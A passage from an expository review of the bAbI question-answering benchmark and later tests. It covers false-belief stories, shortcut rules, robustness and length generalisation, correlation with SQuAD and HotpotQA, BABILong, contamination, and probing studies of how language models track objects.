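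These answers are evidence that T5 had not built a situation model, since with one it could have answered both forms of the question. T5 is a pretrained model, and nobody reported the same test for the entity network or STM. The entity network builds its record before it receives the question, so the question's wording could affect only how the network reads from its slots.

### Characters with false beliefs

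Every question in Dyna-bAbI is about what is actually true in the story. People can also keep track of a character's false beliefs, an ability that psychologists call *theory of mind* and that the original bAbI tasks don't test. In the standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Most three-year-olds say Sally will look for the marble in the box, while older children say she will look in the basket.

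Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017), in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, turned this test into bAbI-style stories about milk in a pantry or a fridge. Sally sees Anne move the milk in half of the test stories and has left the room in the other half. The researchers varied whether the training stories stated Sally's beliefs, and trained the end-to-end memory network ten times for each condition and setting.

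In one condition, the training stories contained sentences such as "Sally believes the milk is in the pantry" and were followed by a question about where Sally searched. The network passed the false-belief test but failed when Sally had seen the milk being moved. Grant and colleagues infer that it had learned to find the sentence that mentions both Sally and a container. In the test, that sentence is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry", which gives the right answer only if Sally missed the move, so the network could pass the false-belief test without taking account of what she had seen. Even when the training stories had the same form as the test stories, the network's median accuracy was only about 55%, little better than guessing between the two containers.

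The researchers then gave the network a separate memory for each character, holding only the sentences that character witnessed. When trained on all the kinds of story, it answered almost perfectly. But the researchers had specified which character witnessed which sentence, and working this out is a large part of the problem.

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, made the stories more varied and added a question about what one character thinks another believes. In all three kinds of story, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry:

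| Story | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
|---|---|---|
| Sally stays in the kitchen | Pantry | Pantry |
| Sally leaves before the move | Fridge | Fridge |
| Sally leaves before the move and returns after Anne has left | Pantry | Fridge |

In the last story, Sally sees the milk in its new place (all containers are transparent), but Anne does not know that Sally has seen it. Other questions cover where the milk is and where it was at the beginning, so that a correct answer about beliefs is less likely to be a lucky guess.

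The best memory network and the best entity network answered everything correctly when each story was a single episode. With several episodes in one story, the memory network scored 82.4% and the entity network 93.7%. A version with separate memories for the characters scored 91.1%. The memory network's worst result, 5.1%, was on questions about where Sally will look for an object when she hasn't seen it being moved. This rose to 97.5% when Nematzadeh and colleagues cut the memory from 50 sentences to 10, so that it could hold at most two episodes. The low score was therefore due more to confusion between episodes than to difficulty with false beliefs.

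### Shortcuts in the false-belief tests

The memory network also did better on the question about Anne's view of Sally than on the question about where Sally will look, which children learn to answer first. *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models* (Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the network only had to recognize the type of story to answer the question about Anne's view. The answer is "pantry" if nobody leaves and "fridge" otherwise, so the word "exited" is enough to identify it. No single word identifies the right answer to the question about Sally. The network's attention fits this explanation. It went to sentences about people leaving for the question about Anne's view, but hardly differed between the types of story for the question about Sally.

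Burns and colleagues also changed the official answer from "fridge" to "pantry" for the story in which Sally misses the move. The network then answered all the questions about Sally correctly, which they take as support for their explanation. But this change makes "pantry" the right answer in all three stories, so the network only had to name where the milk was now, and the result does not prove that it had been classifying stories.

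*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) gives better evidence that the tests have shortcuts. It presents a short list of rules that give the correct answer to every question in the 2018 data without using any information about who the characters are. To answer where Sally will look, the rule is to give the milk's last location before the last "exited". If nobody leaves after the story first mentions where the milk is, the rule is to give the milk's final location.

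When Sally leaves and Anne then moves the milk, the milk's last place before the exit is the fridge. When Anne also leaves after the move, hers is the last exit, and the milk's last place before it is the pantry. The rule gives the correct answer in both cases, although it does not depend on who left.

Le and colleagues built a set of stories, ToMi, to keep such rules from working. The same random generator produces every type of story, changes the order in which people leave and return, and adds other characters and irrelevant statements such as "Oliver dislikes the kitchen". Each story comes with six questions, and a story counts as solved only if a network answers all six correctly.

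| Method | All questions | Stories with all six right | Where will a character with a false belief look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that ignore the characters | 77.5% | 36.5% | Not given |
| Memory network | 77.2% | 44.3% | 12.6% |
| Entity network | 90.6% | 66.8% | 55.0% |

The average over all questions hides most of the failure, since many ask only where things are or were. The memory network scored 85.5% on questions about where a character will look for an object if the character knew its real location, and 12.6% if not. Choosing randomly between the two containers would score higher than that, so the network probably named the object's real location most of the time. The entity network did much better, and Le and colleagues credit its design, which keeps track of the state of the world. But it scored only 36.6% on questions about what one character thinks another falsely believes.

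### Irrelevant sentences, longer stories and unfamiliar names

A very small change to a story can cause errors. Nematzadeh and colleagues trained networks on clean stories, then tested them on stories with a 10% chance of an irrelevant sentence before each original sentence. Le and colleagues give the inserted sentence as "Phone rang." On single episodes, accuracy fell from 100% to 90.3% for the memory network and to 94.6% for the entity network. These episodes have four, five or seven sentences, so about four in ten would contain an insertion. If the three lengths are equally common, the memory network failed on nearly a quarter of the affected stories and the entity network on about an eighth.

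Nematzadeh and colleagues go too far in concluding that none of the models could use the meaning of the sentences in their reasoning. If a word never appears in training, the network never adjusts the numbers that represent it, so even a network with a sound rule for milk and pantries might react unpredictably to "phone". But the result does show that we can infer little from the networks' perfect scores about how they handle stories with one extra sentence.

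The evidence on longer stories is mixed. The entity network performed well on longer stories in the grid task described earlier. The memory network can lose the beginning of a long story because it has too few memory slots. Le and colleagues give this reason for its score of 71.9% on questions about where an object was at the beginning of multi-episode stories, compared with 100% on single episodes. Length is a problem for pretrained models too. After training on varied stories of 20 sentences, T5 scored only 77% to 78% on the original questions with three or more facts, and Tamari and colleagues attribute this mainly to the much longer stories in the original data.

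To test networks on unfamiliar names, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, combined eight tasks that share the same four characters and added five new characters. Alex appeared in the training stories for all eight tasks, Glenn in six, Jordan in four, Mike in two and Logan in only one. The test covered all 40 combinations of a new name and a task, 19 of which had not occurred in training. A network that has learned to count what a person is holding should also be able to count what Logan is holding, even if it has only seen Logan in stories for another task.

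Their own network is recurrent and stores facts as triples. From "Mary went to the kitchen", it can compute one vector for Mary, one for the relation "is at" and one for the kitchen. It adds the product of all three to its memory, a cube of numbers, and later recovers the kitchen's vector by multiplying the cube by the vectors for Mary and "is at". If it has learned a vector for Logan, it should be able to combine that vector with any relation without further training.

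Schlag and Schmidhuber report high accuracy on the untrained combinations and better generalization than the previous best model. The network also averaged 1.3% error on the original tasks over ten jointly trained runs. Inside a network trained on task 3, they found four clearly separate groups of vectors for the four characters. Places were less clearly separated. The kitchen shared a group with the bathroom, and the garden shared one with the hallway.

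A later test, *Sys-bAbI*, gave less favorable results. It swaps words between tasks, so that each task's test stories contain words that were not in its training stories. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024) reports a large performance gap between ordinary and swapped stories for existing memory networks, including STM and the network of Schlag and Schmidhuber. Results improved with an added component that separates a sentence into its parts more carefully. *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning* (2024), which uses the same test, describes its aim as text understanding that does not depend on the task.

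### What the failures say about the rule and the architecture

STM did not learn to follow carried objects and resolve simple pronouns in general. It answered 99.9% of the ordinary questions in tasks 2 and 11 correctly, but 67.6% of those in the mixed test, where stories put a pronoun and a carried object together. Whatever it had learned agreed with the rules of English on the original stories but not on many of the mixed ones. Its accuracy on the new combinations may be lower than 67.6%, since some questions in the mixed test may depend only on familiar ones.

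We cannot tell from the score which part of the rule was too narrow. In the story about John and the milk, a network might have learned that an object moves with its carrier but fail to connect "he" with John. Replacing "he" with "John" would test this. If the network then answered "garden", its rule for carried objects would still work, and the fault would be in how it handles pronouns. If it still answered wrongly, the rule itself would have failed in the unfamiliar context.

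The failures are even weaker evidence of what these architectures could learn. The same T5 model scored 49.6% on the seven-task mixture with its original training stories and 95.8% with more varied ones, but Tamari and colleagues did not train the entity network or STM on the varied stories. Those networks might improve as much as T5 did, or they might need a design change like the separate vectors for names and relations. Training them all on the varied stories would help to decide this. Researchers would need to report several seeds, because runs with nearly perfect scores on ordinary stories could still differ widely on mixed ones, and the published figures for the entity network and STM come from the best of ten runs.

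## Comparison with ordinary text and with current language models

A program generated all the stories discussed so far, including the more varied ones. If bAbI scores predict how well a model can learn to handle ordinary text, models that do well on the tasks should also do well on tests made from such text. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, checked this for twenty question-answering models published between 2016 and 2020. Ten have no pretraining, including BiDAF and RaSoR, which both use LSTMs, and the other ten are pretrained language models such as RoBERTa. The study did not include the memory networks described earlier, so it can test whether bAbI scores are predictive for other models but doesn't show how the memory networks would do on ordinary text.

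Liu and colleagues compared how well each model design learns bAbI with how well it learns SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They trained and tested every model on each benchmark separately, so they never tested a bAbI-trained network on SQuAD. They used the eleven bAbI tasks that the models can answer by marking words in the text.

### Measuring agreement between two tests

Suppose model *i* scores *x*ᵢ on one test and *y*ᵢ on the other, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*. Liu and colleagues used two measures of agreement:

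- Pearson's *r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)
- Kendall's *τ* = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Pearson's *r* is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. Kendall's *τ* depends only on which model in each pair does better, regardless of the size of the difference. Liu and colleagues treat a *τ* above 0.8 as high. SQuAD's agreement with five other human-written tests ranges from 0.77 to 0.94.

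Tamari and colleagues used the same models to compare SQuAD with the original bAbI tasks and with their mixed stories:

| Compared with SQuAD | *r* | *τ* |
|---|---|---|
| Seven original tasks, lowest to highest | −0.40 to 0.08 | −0.35 to 0.03 |
| Mixed stories, two tasks | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Mixed stories, seven tasks | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The figures for the original tasks are hard to interpret because they appear to come from models trained on 9,000 questions per task, and most of these models score 100%. On task 1, eighteen of the twenty models score 100%, so the correlation depends entirely on the other two.

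The scores vary more with 900 training questions. In the task 2 scores that Liu and colleagues list, 88 of the 190 pairs of models rank in the same order as on SQuAD, 93 rank in the opposite order, and 9 are tied. This gives a *τ* of about −0.03, so task 2 was no better than chance at predicting which of two models would do better on SQuAD.

For the seven-task mixture, Tamari and colleagues list scores for nineteen of the models, which form 171 pairs. The model that scores higher on the mixture also scores higher on SQuAD in 152 pairs and lower in the other 19, so *τ* is 133/171, or 0.78. However, in 90 of these pairs only one model is pretrained, and it scores higher on both tests in all 90. The agreement is weaker within the two groups, with a *τ* of 0.64 among the pretrained models and 0.39 among the others. Much of the overall agreement therefore arises because pretraining helps on both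 tests.

High agreement with SQuAD also does not prove that a test measures understanding. Liu and colleagues built a test whose passages consist of 150 random words. Each question repeats a short stretch of the passage with one word missing, which the model has to find. A program also replaces some of the other words in the question with related ones and drops or moves others. Although the passages mean nothing, this test ranked the models without pretraining much as SQuAD did.

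Both tests reward matching a question to similar words in a passage. The bAbI tasks hardly test this, because a football is always called "football". In another artificial test, made from database entries, all the models scored close to 100% once the researchers gave each thing only one name. bAbI's small vocabulary may therefore explain part of its poor agreement with SQuAD.

### Does failing bAbI predict failure on real text?

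According to the prerequisite argument, a model that fails a bAbI task will likely fail on real text that requires the same kind of reasoning. The scores of individual models are a more direct test of this than a correlation. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 900 training questions for each bAbI task. HotpotQA is a set of human-written questions about Wikipedia articles, intended to require combining several facts.

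| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaSoR | 100 | 60 | 71 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| BiDAF | 100 | 42 | 53 | 67.4 | 50.9 |
| BiDAF++ (extended BiDAF) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69.5 | 53.9 |
| RoBERTa, large | 100 | 39 | 53 | 87.0 | 64.6 |
| SpanBERT, large | 61 | 38 | 9 | 88.7 | 66.6 |

BiDAF scores 18 points lower than RaSoR on both task 2 and task 3 but 2.5 points higher on SQuAD. The pretrained models' results are even further from the prediction. RoBERTa fails tasks 2 and 3, and SpanBERT fails all three, yet both score much higher on SQuAD than BiDAF++, which answered every question in these tasks correctly.

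Many SQuAD questions closely resemble a single sentence in the passage, so a model that cannot chain facts may still answer them. SQuAD alone is therefore not a fair test of the prediction. HotpotQA is closer to what Weston and colleagues had in mind, and SpanBERT has the second-highest score of the twenty models on it. Unless HotpotQA also has shortcuts, SpanBERT's failure on the bAbI tasks did not predict a failure on real text.

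After training on 9,000 questions per task, the smaller version of SpanBERT answered 99.9% of the questions in task 3 correctly but only 57% of those in task 1. Task 3 requires combining three facts, while task 1 requires finding only one, so the failure on task 1 probably reflects training more than ability.

Its scores after 900 questions resemble those of the memory network that Kaushik and Lipton trained without the question:

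| Task | SpanBERT, smaller version | Memory network, story only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Single supporting fact | 57 | 53 |
| 4 Two-argument relations | 60 | 59 |
| 11 Basic coreference | 75 | 71 |
| 12 Conjunction | 75 | 74 |
| 13 Compound coreference | 95 | 94 |

SpanBERT may thus have learned to ignore the question on these tasks, as the 2015 LSTM may have. Liu and colleagues note that they did not fully tune each model for each benchmark, and tried only the settings normally used for SQuAD and five random ones. A low bAbI score is therefore weak evidence that a model will do badly on ordinary text, at least until someone has ruled out a failure in training.

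### Memory networks on children's books

The group behind bAbI also tested memory networks on ordinary text. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) took 21-sentence passages from children's books and removed a word from the last sentence of each. The task, called the Children's Book Test, is to choose the missing word from ten candidates. Its vocabulary has more than 53,000 words, compared with about 150 in bAbI. Liu and colleagues' twenty models rank in almost the same order on this test as on SQuAD, with a *τ* of 0.85 for common nouns and 0.88 for names.

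| Reader | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| People, whole passage | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| People, last sentence only | 52.0% | 64.4% |
| Most frequent candidate in the passage | 33.5% | 28.1% |
| LSTM, whole passage | 41.8% | 56.0% |
| LSTM, last sentence only | 40.8% | 54.1% |
| Memory network, one sentence per slot | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Memory network, one word per slot | 43.1% | 56.2% |
| Memory network, short windows of text | 49.3% | 55.4% |
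| The same, trained to pick the right window | 66.6% | 63.0% |

The LSTM gained at most two points from reading the other twenty sentences, while people gained 17 to 30. An external memory helped, but not in the form that had worked on bAbI, which stored one sentence per slot. In that form, the memory network did about as well as a program that counts words.

The best network stored short windows of text around each mention of a candidate answer. It learned to rank one window around the correct answer above the windows around other candidates, on the assumption that such a window was the relevant one. It made a single lookup. Hill and colleagues found that additional hops helped only the version with one word per slot, although on bAbI they had been essential for chaining facts.

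The memory network that best predicted missing names was also worse than the LSTM at predicting missing verbs, scoring 69.0% against 81.8%. These networks are long out of date, but they are the most direct evidence from their time on the question. The idea of an external memory carried over to ordinary text, but not in the form that did well on bAbI.

### Language models on bAbI

Current language models have already learned from vast amounts of text, and for the bAbI tasks they usually get a few example questions in the prompt instead of thousands in training. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *BABILong*, tested 34 language models on the first tasks. On the plain stories, the median accuracy was 99% on task 1, 64% on task 2, 38% on task 3 and 28% on counting. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85% on task 2, and no model reached 80% on task 3.

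The best entity networks of 2016, trained on thousands of questions per task, passed all of these tasks but could not reliably handle an inserted sentence such as "Phone rang." GPT-4 could summarize a novel or explain a joke, yet it would rank below them by bAbI score. It therefore makes little sense to rank models' language understanding by their bAbI scores.

BABILong hides the sentences of a bAbI story among sentences from old books, so the text can be millions of words long. With this filler, most models answered questions about a single fact well only up to about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4 did so up to 16,000 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000. On task 2, every model's score fell below 85% once the text contained filler.

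A search program that first selects the sentences most similar to the question did not solve the problem. For "Where is the milk?", it may find "Mary got the milk there" but miss "Mary travelled to the hallway", which has little in common with the question. The memory network's second hop avoids this error.

These scores are from 2024 and do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. However, *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes the three-fact task as one on which even frontier models still had room to improve. *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* (2026) identifies difficulty combining facts as one cause of failure in smaller models, with up to 8 billion parameters. These models failed the three-fact questions even when an added memory supplied every fact accurately.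 On task 4, by contrast, the memory lost some of the evidence before the model could use it.

Scoring differences can also affect comparisons. *Voltic* (2026) describes the official scorer as accepting any answer whose first sentence contains the correct word, while *Randomized YaRN* reports exact-match scores. If the correct answer is "garden", the response "The milk is in the garden" would pass the official scorer as described but fail a strict exact match.

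### Recurrent memory in long documents

Small recurrent models trained on BABILong did much better on it than GPT-4. A *recurrent memory transformer* reads a text in segments of 512 tokens and carries a short list of memory vectors from one segment to the next, much as an LSTM carries its state. Kuratov and colleagues built one from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 137 million parameters, and trained it separately on each task with 10,000 examples. They started with short texts and gradually lengthened them to 16,000 tokens.

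*In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, reported results for texts of up to 11 million tokens, more than 600 times the length used in training. A later version of the model with an associative memory answered single-fact questions in texts of 50 million tokens.

A longer text does not give the network more facts to remember. Task 1 has between two and ten facts at any length, so the network mainly has to ignore the filler. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that the small bAbI vocabulary makes this easier, because a trained model can quickly learn which words distinguish the facts from the books. The results are good evidence that a recurrent model can preserve a few facts over a very long text, but it can do so without understanding any of the text in between.

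More recent systems use a large language model as the recurrent step. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (2026) compares systems that read a document in pieces and keep written notes, testing them on ten bAbI tasks in texts of up to a million tokens. One system rewrites all its notes, up to 4,096 tokens, after every piece. The paper's own method divides the same space into four parts. These systems start with a 14-billion-parameter model already trained on English, so their scores are weak evidence of what a small network could learn from the stories alone.

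### What a score measures after pretraining

For language models tested without special training, bAbI scores appear to reflect general ability. Kuratov and colleagues found that scores on the plain stories correlate strongly with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, though the correlation weakens as they add filler. This is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, who trained every model on the tasks first. Without such training, a model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, and models that learned more elsewhere tend to do better on most tests.

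Pretraining also raises the possibility of *contamination*, the presence of test material in the training data. The bAbI files have been on the open web since 2015, along with many papers and programs that quote them, so a large collection of web text could easily include them. Contamination is therefore plausible for current models, but it has not been established for any particular one.

Kuratov and colleagues call generated tests "immune" to contamination because anyone can produce new stories. A new story does prevent a model from recalling the exact answer, but BABILong still uses the original names, places and sentence patterns. A model that has seen thousands of bAbI stories could therefore have learned the conventions of the program that generates them. *PERK* (2025) takes its filler from web pages newer than the model's training data, but this does not make the bAbI sentences new.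 Whatever exposure the 2024 models had to bAbI, most did not come close to passing task 3.

A stricter test uses new stories with unfamiliar names and places. Spiegelhalter and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 to measure how much a language model gains from synthetic training data. Their model initially scored 54.9% on the bAbI tasks with five examples in the prompt. They then trained it further on bAbI stories, mixed with ordinary web text to preserve what it had already learned.

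One version of the training data repeated the original 1,000 examples per task many times, and the other used up to hundreds of thousands of different examples with new names and places. For the same total amount of text, the varied examples led to much higher accuracy on stories about people and places that the model had not seen in training. Accuracy stopped improving after about 300 million tokens.

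The bAbI score is useful here for comparing training data, but the improvement on bAbI did not make the model better at reasoning in general. Its average score on other tests stayed roughly stable if at least 5% to 10% of the training text was ordinary web text, but the model got worse at arithmetic word problems. One problem asks how many of 40 screws are left after building four tables, each with four legs that need two screws apiece. The original model correctly answered 8. After training on bAbI, the model failed to account for each leg needing two screws and answered 24. Adding mathematical text to the training mixture prevented the decline in arithmetic.

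### How language models keep track of objects

Two 2026 studies examine the skill behind many bAbI tasks, keeping track of where things are, without using bAbI. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote templates for short, readable stories in which people move objects between places. They tested language models and 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

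People correctly named an object's final location 87.2% of the time when a single object stayed in one place, and 65.0% of the time when three objects moved among three places. These averages exclude participants who scored below 50%. Weston and colleagues said that people can get every bAbI question right, but under time pressure even a competent reader loses track of some objects. A pass mark of 95% therefore requires more accuracy than ordinary reading does.

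For models not trained to answer questions, Drożdż and Heilbron checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct ending of a sentence than to a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 53.5% for a model with 70 million parameters to 89.6% for one with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes at any level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely things made little difference, so the models were not just relying on where such objects usually belong.

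These high scores do not show how the models produce their answers. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three models as they read simpler texts about objects in seven numbered boxes. A text might say that a watch is put into box 1 and a jar is removed from box 2, then end with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read information from this activity at that last word.

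| What the probe tries to read | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box each mentioned object is in | Below 30% | About 12% |
| Whether a mentioned object is in the box asked about | Nearly 90% | About 50% |

These figures are for CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model. If it had kept a full, updated record of the boxes as it read, the first probe should have done much better. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts all at once when it reaches the question. In this respect it resembles the memory network more than the entity network.

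A probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so the researchers also ran the model on a second text, with the same structure but different objects in a different order, and copied part of its activity from that run into the original one. The model then named the objects in the original text at the positions indicated by the second text. It had evidently been storing the answer's position and looking up the word there.

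Tang and colleagues also found that when an object is removed from a box in the text, the model marks the object in a way that makes it a less likely answer for any box, not just the one it came from. If a jar is removed from box 2 and another jar is in box 5, this mark could cause the model to miss the jar in box 5. They used the mechanism to predict several kinds of error, found those errors in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by canceling the mark.

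A language model can thus answer many questions about a changing situation without updating a situation model as it reads. This finding applies to models that answer immediately. Models that reason in writing first can write down each change as they go, and Tang and colleagues cite studies in which this helped models track longer series of changes.
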